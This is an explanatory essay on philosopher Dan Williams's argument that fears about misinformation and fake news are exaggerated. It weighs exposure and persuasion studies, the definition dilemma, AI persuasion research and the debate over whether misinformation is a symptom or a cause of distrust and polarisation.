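# Dan Williams's case against alarm about misinformation and fake news

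## What does Williams claim, and what does he mean by misinformation?

Dan Williams is a philosopher at the University of Sussex and a fellow at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He also writes a newsletter, Conspicuous Cognition. Since 2022 he has argued that politicians, journalists and many researchers in Western democracies exaggerate the danger of misinformation and misunderstand why people believe false things.

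Much of the dispute depends on how broadly "misinformation" is defined. In the narrow sense, it means claims that are plainly and demonstrably false, regardless of who spreads them or why. In the broad sense, it means anything that misleads, including facts selected or framed to give a false impression. Disinformation is misinformation spread to deceive. Fake news, the main worry of 2016 and 2017, means invented stories that imitate news reports. The standard example is the story that the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump.

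### The alarm after 2016

Britain's vote to leave the European Union and Trump's election as US president came within five months of each other, and many political commentators had expected neither. In *The focus on misinformation leads to a profound misunderstanding*, a September 2022 post on a London School of Economics blog, Williams describes the explanation that took hold: false claims had multiplied, and many people had believed them and made bad decisions as a result. The supposed culprits varied (Russian trolls, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, right-wing propaganda, social media platforms), but the explanation was otherwise the same. When Covid-19 arrived, the director-general of the World Health Organization said the world was fighting an "infodemic" as well as a pandemic.

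In January 2024, the World Economic Forum (2024) reported that nearly 1,500 risk experts, policymakers and industry leaders ranked false information as the greatest global risk of the next two years, ahead of extreme weather. It came first again in 2025, according to *Environmental risks dominate ten year horizon*, a summary by the sustainability think tank IISD. Williams attacked the 2024 ranking in his newsletter as a product of exaggerated and oversimplified ideas about what misinformation does. A survey of this kind records what well-placed people fear but doesn't measure harm.

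In *On Highbrow Misinformation*, a later newsletter essay, Williams summarizes the alarmed view as the belief that misinformation is widespread, is much worse than in the recent past, and drives the political trends that worry people, especially populism. Others also blame it for vaccine refusal. In *Higher-order misinformation*, the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris (2024) calls this view the "crisis narrative" and the reaction against it the "backlash". He places Williams in the backlash, but cautions that many scholars belong partly to both camps.

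### What Williams holds instead

Williams makes four claims against the crisis narrative, and a reader could accept one while rejecting the next.

Williams thinks most people in Western democracies rarely meet plain falsehoods because they get their news from mainstream outlets, while a small minority of conspiracy theorists and hyper-partisans consumes most of them. He also thinks people are hard to persuade. People check whether what others tell them is plausible and whether the source deserves trust, among other things, and psychologists call these mental checks epistemic vigilance. In a June 2023 essay for Boston Review, Williams argued that these checks, if anything, leave people too stubborn rather than too gullible.

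Williams's third claim is that misinformation is more often a symptom of conflict than its source. People who distrust institutions look for material that suits them, as do people affected by affective polarisation, the dislike and distrust between supporters of rival parties. He traces misinformation to motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by what a person wants to believe rather than by accuracy alone. Even a motivated reasoner needs something that looks like evidence, and that need creates what Williams calls a marketplace of rationalisations, in which pundits and media outlets win money or status by justifying what an audience already wants to believe. He compares these suppliers to defence lawyers, who cannot ignore the facts but can spin them.

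If Williams is right, censorship, debunking and inoculation address the wrong problem because they treat the public as dupes. In inoculation, or prebunking, researchers warn people about false claims or manipulative techniques before they encounter them. He suspects that these warnings make people more suspicious of everything without making them better at telling true items from false ones.

Williams's emphasis has changed. The 2022 post dealt mainly with gullibility and rationalisation. The Boston Review essay, a review of the psychologist Sander van der Linden's book *Foolproof*, added the problem of definition. *Misinformation is the symptom not the disease*, from December 2023, emphasised causes. The newsletter posts began in 2024, with the attack on the World Economic Forum's ranking and a February post on misinformation experts. In 2025 Williams returned to the symptom argument in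 an essay for the magazine Asterisk. He was still discussing the subject in May 2026, when he gave a talk at Northeastern University, *The Focus on Misinformation in Science and Society* (Williams 2026).

Williams accepts that misinformation sometimes deceives and harms people. In a 2022 interview, Nautilus' *What is misinformation doing to us*, he said of propaganda duping people, "I don't want to say that never happens." In Boston Review he called it "absurd to deny that people are sometimes duped by harmful falsehoods". He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in a July 2025 podcast, *Dan Williams on Misinformation*, that it is "not a great thing" when people with conspiratorial worldviews consume a lot of low-quality content. But he denies that such content explains Brexit or Trump's victory. His claim about exposure also covers only well-studied Western countries. This restriction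 matters because in India in 2018, false rumours about child kidnappers spread through WhatsApp groups and incited at least 16 lynchings, in which 29 people died.

### The dilemma about definitions

How much misinformation there is depends on how researchers define it, and Williams thinks both a narrow and a broad definition have drawbacks. If they count only clear-cut falsehoods, they can identify misinformation with some objectivity, but they find little of it, and most of what they find reaches people who already agree with it. A broader definition that includes cherry-picking, missing context and slanted framing makes misinformation common and probably influential. But someone then has to decide which context matters and which omissions are excusable, and those decisions depend partly on people's values. Misinformation in this broad sense also appears in newspapers, universities and public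 bodies, including those that propose to police it.

In the February 2024 post, Williams calls the broad concept of misinformation "expansive, amorphous, and value-laden" and concludes that we should not trust misinformation experts to apply it. *Do conservative misinformation experts exist?*, an article on the conservative opinion site MercatorNet, quotes the post. Williams named the trade-off in the title of his talk at a conference of the Knowledge in Crisis research cluster, *The Misinformation Dilemma: Balancing Objectivity and Explanation*.

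A newspaper story from January 2021 shows how hard it is to define misinformation. Gregory Michael, a doctor, received a Pfizer Covid-19 vaccine just before the end of 2020 and died suddenly on 3 January. The South Florida Sun Sentinel reported the death, and the Chicago Tribune republished the report under a headline about a "healthy" doctor who had died two weeks after vaccination. The story was factual and made clear that the authorities had not established a link. More than 54 million people in the United States saw it on Facebook, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A Field's Dilemmas* (2024), a feature from the magazine Science. Many of them probably read only the headline. The American Psychological Association considers the story a prime example of health misinformation because of its framing, while Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, thinks it unhelpful to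 call it misinformation. Both know the facts of the case, and it is hard to think of another fact that would settle their disagreement.

The choice of definition greatly changes how large the problem appears. Fabricated news makes up 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet, by one estimate in the Pulitzer Center feature, while a single accurate headline reached tens of millions of people. Zeng and Brennen (2023) argue in *Misinformation* that nobody can measure the scale of the problem accurately without comparable definitions. Mounk suspects that the word's ambiguity is part of its appeal, since a speaker can use it to imply that an opponent has lied when the two only disagree about emphasis.

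The broad definition is not always as subjective as Williams says. Jennifer Allen, of the University of Pennsylvania, and her colleagues studied vaccine stories on Facebook. They found that misleading headlines from reputable outlets lowered people's intention to get vaccinated more in total than fake news did, because far more users saw them. This partly supports Williams, since more of the damage came from the respectable press. But it also weakens his charge of subjectivity, because Allen's team measured the effect of misleading content instead of relying on taste. Harris defends a broad definition along similar lines, counting as misinformation whatever is prone to distort its audience's thinking, true or not.

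A distortion has to be a departure from some standard. Good evidence provides one for vaccine risks, but on other subjects there may be none that all sides accept. Mounk offers two examples from American politics. People who campaign about police shootings of unarmed citizens focus on a small share of violent deaths, and those who campaign about crimes by immigrants without legal status may leave out that immigrants, on average, do not appear to commit more crime than anyone else. Both groups are selective, but whether either misleads depends a good deal on why one thinks the subject matters.

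Williams expects experts to apply the broad label selectively, and some circumstantial evidence supports this. In a 2023 survey of 150 misinformation researchers, more than half were inclined to count clickbait headlines as misinformation. MercatorNet reproduces the survey's figures on political leaning, in which 126 of 148 respondents put themselves left of centre and 7 right of it. These figures don't prove that anyone labels unfairly, but they suggest that a researcher who did so against the right would meet few colleagues with a motive to object.

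Williams's own example of expert error is an influential 2018 article in Science, *The spread of true and false news online*, which reported that falsehood travelled farther and faster than truth on Twitter. Williams objects that the researchers generalised about true and false claims from those that six fact-checking organisations had rated. This objection does not undermine the finding about fact-checked rumours. But most true statements are never fact-checked, so extending the finding to news in general needs an argument.

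### Highbrow misinformation

Williams wants only experts who announce scientific findings and officials who make policy to define misinformation strictly. He told Mounk that ordinary citizens and journalists may use the word broadly, and he does so himself in *On Highbrow Misinformation*. That essay provides the evidence for the broad half of the dilemma, and a version of it appeared in the political magazine Persuasion as *How to Confront Highbrow Misinformation*. The journalist Matt Yglesias had already written about "elite misinformation". Williams prefers "highbrow", a term he takes from the philosopher Joseph Heath, because Trump and Elon Musk are elites by any ordinary measure, but their falsehoods are not what people mean by "elite misinformation".

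His strongest case concerns "grooming gangs" in Britain. A 2020 Home Office report stated that the ethnicity of offenders in group-based child sexual exploitation was in line with that of the general population, and other official reports and the mainstream media repeated this. Baroness Casey, who later reviewed the subject, pointed out that nobody had recorded the perpetrators' ethnicity in two-thirds of cases, so the data could not support the statement. In three areas with data, men of Asian ethnicity were over-represented among suspects. A milder case is the gender pay gap. Politicians and journalists often present a difference in average pay, which does not control for occupation or hours, as a difference in pay for the same job.

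Williams also argues that people are bad at noticing their own biases but good at noticing other people's, so an institution with varied staff can correct individual errors. But he says highly educated professionals have become more uniformly progressive on cultural questions over the past couple of decades. When nearly everyone in a newsroom or a department leans the same way, their errors reinforce each other. These errors come from what people choose to report, omit and emphasise, and are rarely outright falsehoods.

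The essay creates difficulties for the rest of his case. Casey showed that the Home Office statement was misleading by checking it against the records, and didn't need to consult anyone's values. Some misinformation in the broad sense can therefore be detected fairly objectively, so the objection to letting experts label it has to rest on their partiality instead.

The other difficulty is how Williams explains false beliefs. In Persuasion, he cites a 2023 survey in which nearly two-thirds of Americans aged 16 to 25 agreed that climate change has doomed humanity, and he blames misleading mainstream reporting. He infers from a false belief that media exposure caused it, which is exactly the kind of inference he distrusts when others make it about populist voters. He could reply that vigilance depends partly on trust in the source, so people who trust a newspaper may absorb its errors while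 ignoring a fake news site. The survey figure alone cannot show that this happened.

Williams says readers should not turn to alternative media. People inside established institutions uncovered almost all the failures he lists, and he thinks those failures "pale in comparison" with the falsehoods of the American populist right. He wants established institutions to reform, with more ideological diversity and stronger norms against groupthink.

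### Telling lies from honest disagreement

Stephan Lewandowsky, who researches misinformation at the University of Bristol, and several colleagues defended their field against its critics in 2024. They concede that some factual disputes cannot be settled neutrally. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. Critics called it racially biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, it wrongly labeled black people as likely to reoffend more than twice as often as white people. Its defenders answered that a given score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both sides were right about the numbers. When rates of reoffending differ between groups, no method can satisfy both standards of fairness, and it would be wrong to accuse either side of misinformation.

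Lewandowsky and colleagues argue that other cases are different because evidence can show that the speakers knew their claims were false. Tobacco companies understood the link between smoking and lung cancer in the 1950s and 1960s while disputing it in public. Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani publicly called the 2020 election a fraud and ten days later told a federal judge, "This is not a fraud case." Internal messages revealed by a defamation suit showed that senior executives and hosts at Fox News disbelieved the allegations about voting machines that their network was airing. Lewandowsky and colleagues also point to software that distinguishes true from false content by its language, with accuracy above 83% for the best models.

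Some of this doesn't answer Williams, since he accepts that plain falsehoods exist and that people can identify them. The stolen-election claim is harder for him to answer. It is misinformation in the narrowest sense, and in August 2023 nearly 70% of Republican voters still questioned the legitimacy of Joe Biden's win. A falsehood can make up a tiny share of what people read and still matter a great deal. Williams can answer that Trump's supporters wanted to believe the election was stolen, but the definition of misinformation doesn't establish that this is why they believed it.

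The argument about intent is a stronger objection to the dilemma, because it gives researchers an alternative to defining misinformation as either plain falsehood or everything misleading. Kate Starbird, who studies election rumours at the University of Washington, told Science that disinformation campaigns often work by amplifying selected news, all or most of which can be true: "Disinformation is not a piece of content. It's a strategy." An investigator with the right documents can expose such a campaign without judging whether every choice of emphasis is misleading.

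This route is slow, however, because it relied on court proceedings and leaked or disclosed files, sometimes decades after the event. A moderator who has to judge a post this afternoon has no such evidence. The software is faster but less useful than its accuracy suggests. If one item in a hundred is false and the program is right 83% of the time about true and false items alike, then out of 1,000 items it would catch about 8 of the 10 falsehoods and wrongly flag about 168 true ones.

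Neither method helps much with the Chicago Tribune headline, which was factually correct and which nobody has shown was meant to deceive. Lewandowsky and colleagues themselves list true but misleading statements among the unsolved problems of fact-checking. Williams's dilemma still holds for such material, except where the impression it gives can be checked against independent evidence, as with vaccine risks or the Home Office's missing records.

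## How much misinformation do people meet, and does it change their minds?

Researchers can directly test Williams's claims that most people in Western democracies rarely encounter outright falsehoods and that people are hard to persuade. The evidence on exposure comes largely from the United States, where several teams have tracked what people watched and browsed around the 2016 and 2020 elections.

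### Counting visits to unreliable sites

In *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020) estimated that fake news makes up 0.15% of Americans' media diet. They combined three commercial panels that recorded television viewing and internet use from 2016 to 2018, the largest of which covered about 100,000 television viewers. The average adult spent 460 minutes a day on media of all kinds, about 14% of it on news. That included 54 minutes of television news and fewer than 10 minutes of online news.

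The researchers couldn't read and judge everything that so many people saw, so they measured the time people spent on 98 websites that fact-checkers, journalists and other academics had already listed as unreliable. The list was broad, including hyperpartisan sites such as Breitbart as well as sites that published made-up stories. Even so, these sites took up only 0.15% of the time people spent on media, or roughly 40 seconds a day, and about 1% of the time they spent on news.

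These percentages depend heavily on the denominator. All 40 seconds were online, and they equal about 7% of the time Americans spent on online news. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found a similar share when they recorded the browsing of 2,525 Americans for six weeks around the 2016 election. Untrustworthy sites made up 6% of the average person's news diet, according to the University of Exeter's *Facebook "prominent gateway" to untrustworthy websites during 2016 US presidential election*. In France, Cordonier and Brest (2021) put unreliable sources at 0.16% of people's time online, or about 5% of their time on online news. The usual range of 1 to 5% of news therefore depends a good deal on whether researchers include television.

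Most people fall well below these averages because a few consume so much. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to American voter records and sampled posts from the accounts each person followed. About 5% of the political links in those posts led to one of 300 listed fake news sites, but 1% of the people studied received 80% of these fake news links. For everyone else, an average of 1.18% of political links led to the listed sites, or about ten links in the last month of the campaign, assuming that people saw one post in twenty. The heaviest consumers' accounts were also unusual, with a median of nearly 4,700 political links in their feeds each day, far more than anyone could read.

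Exposure was also higher on the right, where 16.3% of people got at least 5% of their political links from fake news sites, compared with 2.5% on the left. In Guess's browsing data, the fifth of Americans with the most conservative news diets made 62% of the visits to untrustworthy sites. Williams is right that the regular audience is small and already partisan. But occasional contact was much more common, with 44% of Americans visiting at least one such site during those six weeks.

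By 2020 that figure had fallen to 26%, as Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023) found in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election*. They followed 1,151 adults and used a list of 1,796 sites, more than three times as long as the earlier one, so the fall was not due to a shorter list. People who visited such sites also made fewer visits and spent less time on each. But the decline came mainly from people with liberal news diets. Among the tenth of people with the most conservative news diets, 85% had visited an untrustworthy site in 2016, and that figure had not changed significantly by 2020.

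A weakness of all these studies is that they rate publishers instead of claims. If a politician lies on the evening news, or a respectable newspaper prints a misleading headline, the exposure counts as reliable news. Allen and colleagues classed no television station as fake, and television supplied about 85% of the news in their data, so their method counts most American news as free of misinformation without checking it. They acknowledge this, and suspect that ordinary news, or avoiding news, misinforms the public more than fake news does. Their figure is good evidence that fake news sites have a small audience, but much weaker evidence that people rarely meet falsehoods.

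### Broader definitions and missing data

Sander van der Linden, the psychologist whose book Williams reviewed, accepts the low figures for fake news but thinks they measure the wrong thing. In Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?*, a 2024 podcast debate, he argued that critics can make the problem look small by defining misinformation as "utterly crazy falsehoods". If researchers also count misleading material, he said, misinformation may make up 20 or 30% of the health content in people's feeds and as many as a quarter of the political images on Facebook. He did not name the studies behind these figures.

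He also pointed out that nobody measures total exposure. People move between Instagram, WhatsApp, TikTok, television and conversations with neighbours, and no dataset covers them all. Van der Linden infers that current estimates may be far too low, partly because he distrusts the platforms' motives for withholding data. This inference is weaker than his complaint about missing data, because counting more platforms would raise the number of falsehoods a person meets, but would raise their share of what the person sees only if the unmeasured sources were worse than the measured ones. Private messages may well be worse, but there is no data to show whether they are.

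The best recent evidence for van der Linden's side comes from Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026). Professional fact-checkers judged individual posts from October 2025 instead of relying on a list of sites. They examined 500 posts per platform in each of France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, and posts with more views were more likely to be sampled. They found false or misleading claims in about 25% of the sampled posts on TikTok, 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and 1% on LinkedIn.

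The researchers found these posts by searching for five subjects that attract false claims: the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half of their search terms were either ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". The percentages are therefore not shares of everything people watch, and the figure of a quarter for TikTok is weaker evidence against Williams than it sounds. If posts of this kind made up a tenth of what a TikTok user watched, the false and misleading ones would come to 2.5% of the total.

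Even so, the European figures somewhat weaken his position. For someone who uses TikTok to learn about a vaccine, the relevant figure is the share of health posts that mislead, not the share of all posts, and health was the largest category of misinformation in the study. Williams's account fits people who get their news from established outlets better than people who get it from short videos.

Williams's claim about exposure may also fit some countries better than others. In *Misinformed about misinformation*, Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024) object that researchers have concentrated on elections and voting, often in Western, English-speaking countries, and have neglected public health, social cohesion and human rights. Williams already limits his claim to well-studied Western countries, so he can accept much of this. But Pasquetto and colleagues add that diaspora communities inside those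 countries face influence operations from both their old and new governments, which mix falsehoods with accurate material. Such a community can meet a lot of misinformation even when the national average is low, often in private chats that browsing panels do not record.

### Why people are hard to persuade

Williams takes much of his account of persuasion from Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris who wrote *Not Born Yesterday*. Williams explains how epistemic vigilance works in *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. By default, people reject a claim that clashes with what they already believe. A speaker can overcome this resistance by giving an argument the listener finds convincing, or by being someone the listener has reason to trust. Trust depends on the situation as well as the person. Williams regards his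 mother as extraordinarily trustworthy, but he wouldn't believe her during a game of poker.

Mercier gives an evolutionary reason to expect this. If people had lost more than they gained by listening to others, they would not have evolved to communicate as much as they do. He told Undark that even three-year-olds can judge whether a speaker has good arguments, relevant expertise and kind intentions. One of the hosts objected that humans did not evolve with social media. Mercier agreed, but thinks the mismatch mainly leads people to reject too much accurate information, as when many ignore hurricane warnings.

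Williams says researchers have found very small effects from mass persuasion in advertising, political campaigns and religious missions, and he sees no reason why misinformation should be an exception. This is an argument by analogy, so direct tests matter more. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* linked Americans' survey answers to their Twitter feeds in 2016. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and most of the exposure was among people who strongly identified as Republicans. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

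Guess, Lockett and colleagues (2020) reached a more mixed conclusion, summarized in their title, *"Fake news" may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims*. The limited effects on wider attitudes support Williams, but the increase in false beliefs does not. People evidently believe some fabrications despite their vigilance, even if they go on to vote as they would have done anyway. Williams allows for cases like this. After the British riots of 2024, he told Hear This Idea that "clear-cut fake news played a role" in them.

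Mercier and van der Linden also argued about Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper in The Lancet, which falsely linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Mercier said that American vaccination rates did not drop when the media covered the story heavily. Van der Linden replied that vaccination had fallen sharply in Britain, and Undark's fact-check confirmed a drop there. The British case shows that a false claim can change what parents do. It is still compatible with epistemic vigilance, because the claim came from a doctor in a leading medical journal, and parents had good reason to trust both. People who filter information by trust have little protection when a trusted source is wrong.

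### What the Facebook vaccine study measured

The Facebook study of Covid vaccination provides the best test of what happens when misleading material comes from trusted sources. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated a story's impact by multiplying how many people see it by how much it changes the mind of someone who does, so a story must both reach people and persuade them to have any impact.

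The researchers measured persuasion in randomised experiments with 18,725 participants. People read headlines from 130 vaccine stories, some of them false, and reported whether they intended to get vaccinated. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that one feature reliably predicted a headline's effect, namely how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. The researchers then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 vaccine-related links that were popular on Facebook from January to March 2021, and combined these predictions with Facebook's viewing figures.

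Headlines with false claims lowered the intention to get vaccinated by about 1.5 percentage points, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. But links that fact-checkers had flagged as false received only 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views, or about one view for every 27 of Facebook's roughly 233 million American users. Multiplying the 1.5-point effect by the number of views per user gives an average drop of about 0.06 points, close to the researchers' own estimate of 0.05.

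Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine did less harm per view than flagged ones, but people saw them hundreds of millions of times. The researchers estimated that these stories lowered vaccination intentions by 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much as the flagged ones. The Chicago Tribune's story about the doctor's death alone had more than six times as many views as all the flagged links. In an exploratory calculation, they estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if nobody had seen the unflagged sceptical stories.

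The ratio of 46 to 1 makes the total harm look more certain than it is. The researchers tested only about 1% of the links and predicted the effects of the rest. They also asked people about their intentions soon after showing them a headline, but a Facebook user may scroll past a headline or forget it before booking an appointment. These problems affect the estimate of total harm more than the comparison. Flagged links would still have had far less impact unless the predictions of their persuasiveness were badly wrong.

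Williams can cite the study because fact-checked falsehoods had a tiny audience and a tiny total effect. Allen said in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) that people are obviously misinformed, "but it doesn't seem like fake news is doing it." Van der Linden can cite the study because his broader definition of misinformation includes misleading content, which may have deterred millions of people from getting a vaccine. Allen and Rand draw both conclusions in Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'*. They accept that fake news is rare, but want researchers, editors and platforms to pay more attention to misleading headlines and to false statements by politicians.

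The study's findings on persuasion are a bigger problem for Williams. An effect of 1.5 points is small, as Mercier would predict, and most people who read a false headline did not change their plans. But small effects add up when a story reaches 50 million people, so a widely read story could still do harm even if individual readers are hard to persuade. Van der Linden makes a similar point about close elections, where a campaign needs to persuade only a few voters. Williams's reassurance therefore depends mostly on exposure being low, and the evidence for that covers only material from disreputable sources.

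### Deepfakes and chatbots

Williams expects AI tools like today's to change less than many people fear. He told Hear This Idea that the internet is already full of arguments for election denial and climate denial, so producing more of them with AI doesn't remove the real obstacles, which are getting attention and earning trust. Someone who spreads a deepfake, a realistic video or recording made with AI, may fool people for a while. But rivals have a strong incentive to expose the fake, and its audience will then trust the source less.

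Newer evidence weakens part of this argument. Science Feedback found that AI had generated 24% of the misinformation in its TikTok sample and 19% on YouTube, and that only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation across all platforms carried a visible label. Some of the videos showed invented doctors giving medical advice. Building a reputation takes years, as Williams says, but people can use AI to imitate a trusted professional in minutes. Science Feedback did not measure how many viewers believed these doctors.

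Chatbots are a harder case for Williams because they can argue. He is hopeful about some uses of them and points to an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with GPT-4 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect lasted. He expected AI's persuasive power to reach a ceiling fairly soon, since he thinks persuasion depends on finding good evidence and arguments, not on any special trick. He was less sure about persuasion over a long period and declined to make confident predictions about superintelligent systems. He added that people might resist once they knew someone was using a chatbot to persuade them.

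Williams expected a ceiling partly because of a preprint by Ben Tappin and colleagues, who found that larger and more sophisticated language models were more persuasive but that the gains soon shrank. The preprint and the interview both date from the time of GPT-4, so neither can show where a ceiling would lie for today's much more capable models. Williams was also most confident of a ceiling when an argument is presented only once. In a conversation, a chatbot can answer a person's particular objections, which an advertisement or a headline cannot do.

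The experiment by Costello and colleagues suggests that a chatbot can persuade some believers in conspiracy theories, whom people often treat as beyond persuasion. Williams described the effects as real, though not massive. They fit his view that people underrate patient argument as a means of persuasion. He suggests that people avoid it partly because arguing with someone who disagrees is unpleasant, a discomfort that a chatbot doesn't have.

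"Persuasion is hard" may therefore hold better for mass messages than for a long exchange with a capable chatbot. But the chatbot in that experiment was arguing against conspiracy theories, and the evidence supported its case. If persuasion depends on good evidence, as Williams thinks, it should be harder for a chatbot to convince someone of a falsehood, but the experiment did not test this.

Exposure matters here too, because the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, and outside an experiment many people would rather not have their political views corrected.

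## Is misinformation a symptom of distrust and polarisation, or a cause of them?

In a December 2023 essay published by the Institute of Art and Ideas, Williams argues that misinformation is often a symptom of existing distrust and political conflict. If most misinformation reaches a small group of people who went looking for it, they must have had some earlier reason to look.

### From distrust to false beliefs

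Williams starts from how people learn about anything complicated, whereas many researchers and officials compare misinformation to a contagious disease. The truth about vaccines or the economy isn't obvious, and hardly anyone can check it alone, so people need reliable sources and have to trust them. A minority of people distrust science, public health bodies and the mainstream media. They reject what these sources tell them, even when it is true, and look elsewhere. Others mainly want content that demonises their political opponents or the elites they resent. People produce false content to suit both audiences.

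Williams gives several reasons for the distrust. Some people have psychological traits that incline them towards paranoid worldviews. Institutions have also damaged their own reputations, for example by telling "noble lies" to manage the public's behaviour or by dismissing legitimate ideas as conspiracy theories. And many people feel, often with reason, that they have no access to power.

Some evidence supports the point about paranoia. Simione, Vagni and colleagues (2025), in *Paranoia affected COVID-19 vaccine refusal by increasing beliefs in conspiracy theories*, found that paranoia and the distrust that goes with it remained barriers to vaccination even as circumstances such as vaccine availability changed. But they also argue that paranoia leads people to refuse vaccines partly by making them believe conspiracy theories. So even where a personality trait comes first, false beliefs may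 still cause some of the harm.

### How the market for justifications works

Distrust explains why someone might be open to false claims, but not why so many people settle on the same ones. *The marketplace of rationalizations* (Williams, 2022) offers an explanation that borrows from economics.

People value some beliefs for reasons other than truth, such as comfort or showing loyalty to a group. Being wrong about politics also does an individual very little harm, since one voter can hardly change a country's trade policy. But people can't simply decide what to believe. Williams points out that no amount of money would get anyone to believe that the moon is made of cheese. People need something that looks like evidence, a requirement he calls the rationalisation constraint. People flatter themselves less about traits that have a clear, objective test, which is one piece of evidence for this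 constraint.

An addict who wants to deny having a drug problem has to come up with the excuses alone, but supporters of a political party can share theirs because they have many of the same wishes, above all that their side is in the right and deserves power. One good argument can serve millions of them, so people can gain money or status by producing it. When new evidence or a rival's argument threatens a cherished belief, demand for justifications rises and more people try to meet it.

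These justifications don't have to be false. Newspapers with mostly Democratic readers cover Republican scandals more, and those with mostly Republican readers cover Democratic ones more, but every story may be accurate. An outright falsehood is riskier to sell because customers have no use for it once they recognise it, so it does best among people who distrust anyone likely to expose it. The radio host Rush Limbaugh told his listeners that government, academia, science and the media were the "Four Corners of Deceit".

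The best evidence that demand comes first is a study of American newspapers by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, which Williams cites. They found that a newspaper's slant matched the politics of its readers, not its owner. After they accounted for geography and readers' preferences, two newspapers with the same owner were no more alike in slant than two chosen at random. Williams gives a similar account of cable television. Fox News increased its regular audience by roughly half between 2000 and 2004 by catering to conservatives, and in 2006 MSNBC dropped its centrist approach to cater to liberals.

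Limbaugh fits Williams's argument less well, because he encouraged the distrust that made his audience receptive. Williams acknowledges that right-wing media partly fuelled that distrust. He also says that causation between polarisation and partisan media is "likely bi-directional", and that stirring up division can be a business strategy. In a paper he describes as speculative, he defends the narrower claim that partisan media largely followed polarisation.

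### Who wanted the stolen election?

The belief that Democrats stole the 2020 US presidential election is a good test of this account. Williams writes in his 2025 Asterisk essay, *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, that more than 60% of Republicans hold this belief.

On the market account, many Republicans were strongly attached to their party and distrusted the mainstream media well before the vote. Trump's defeat threatened their belief that their side deserved to govern, so they wanted reasons to think he hadn't lost. Lawyers, broadcasters and online commentators competed to provide them. When election officials and reporters refuted the claims, many Republicans could dismiss the refutations because they didn't trust the people making them. Competition would also explain why Fox News broadcast allegations that its own hosts disbelieved, since a network that refused to air them could lose viewers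 to one that did.

On the rival account, Trump's supporters believed the election had been stolen because he told them so and they trusted him. Few of them would have come up with a detailed theory about voting machines by themselves. Williams accepts much of this, writing that an "intensive top-down disinformation campaign" by Trump and other Republican leaders supported the belief.

His 2022 paper also lends the objection some support. Partisans often have no firm views on policy and adopt whatever their leaders say, which is how Republican voters came to accept Trump's reversals on trade and foreign policy. If leaders can change their supporters' minds about trade, they can presumably do so about an election. Williams answers by distinguishing beliefs that people merely happen to hold from beliefs they want to hold. Republican positions on trade changed, but right-wing media kept arguing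 that Democrats were dangerous and Republicans should win. On this view, Trump could choose the story, but his supporters already wanted one of that kind. In a footnote, though, Williams allows that elites may also manipulate what their audiences want.

Surveys give a rough idea of how much each account explains. Williams reports that about 30 to 40% of liberal voters endorse beliefs about election fraud when their own party loses. If disappointment produces roughly that much belief without a campaign like Trump's, it doesn't explain why at least another 20 percentage points of Republicans believe in fraud. Trump's campaign is an obvious possible explanation, but so is Republicans' greater distrust of the media, and answers about different elections are not strictly comparable. Nobody can know how many Republicans would have believed in fraud if Trump had conceded.

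Williams also mentions in the paper, but sets aside, the possibility that one person can be powerful enough to create a market alone, as when an authoritarian ruler rewards people for saying what the ruler wants to hear. Trump was in a somewhat similar position after the election. He was a president who wanted to hear that he had won, and he could reward the lawyers and officials who told him so. Millions of voters may have wanted the same story, but the demand did not necessarily start with them. If it started with Trump, the market account could be right about how the claim spread, but calling the claim "a symptom of public distrust" would poorly describe how it began.

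### Is the choice a false one?

Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues made the main reply to the symptom argument in *Thinking Clearly About Misinformation* (2024). They call the choice between symptom and cause a false dichotomy, because symptoms can have effects of their own. Someone who distrusts health officials may be more likely to believe a false claim about a vaccine. Believing it may make them trust officials even less and so become more open to the next false claim.

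Tay and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which all misinformation disappears and everything else stays the same. If misinformation were merely a symptom, nothing further would change, which they find implausible. People sometimes form false beliefs, such as superstitions, on their own, but the supposed link between vaccination and autism would hardly have spread if the media had not publicised Wakefield's fraudulent research.

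The thought experiment counts against the claim that misinformation is only a symptom, but Williams doesn't make that claim. Despite his essay's blunt title, he writes that misinformation is "often" a symptom and that this is the better view "in many cases". He and Tay's team can therefore agree that causation runs both ways and disagree only about how much each direction matters.

Tay and colleagues compare this to explaining a fire. A fire needs both a lit match and oxygen, but the match is usually the better explanation because oxygen is nearly always present. For the claim that the 2020 US election was stolen, the better explanation depends on what one wants to explain. Most Americans who followed the news heard the claim, and mainly Republicans believed it, so partisanship and distrust explain who believed it. But Republicans had been partisan and distrustful for years, so explaining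 why this particular belief spread in late 2020 requires mentioning the people who promoted it. Much of the disagreement over symptoms and causes comes from treating these two questions as the same.

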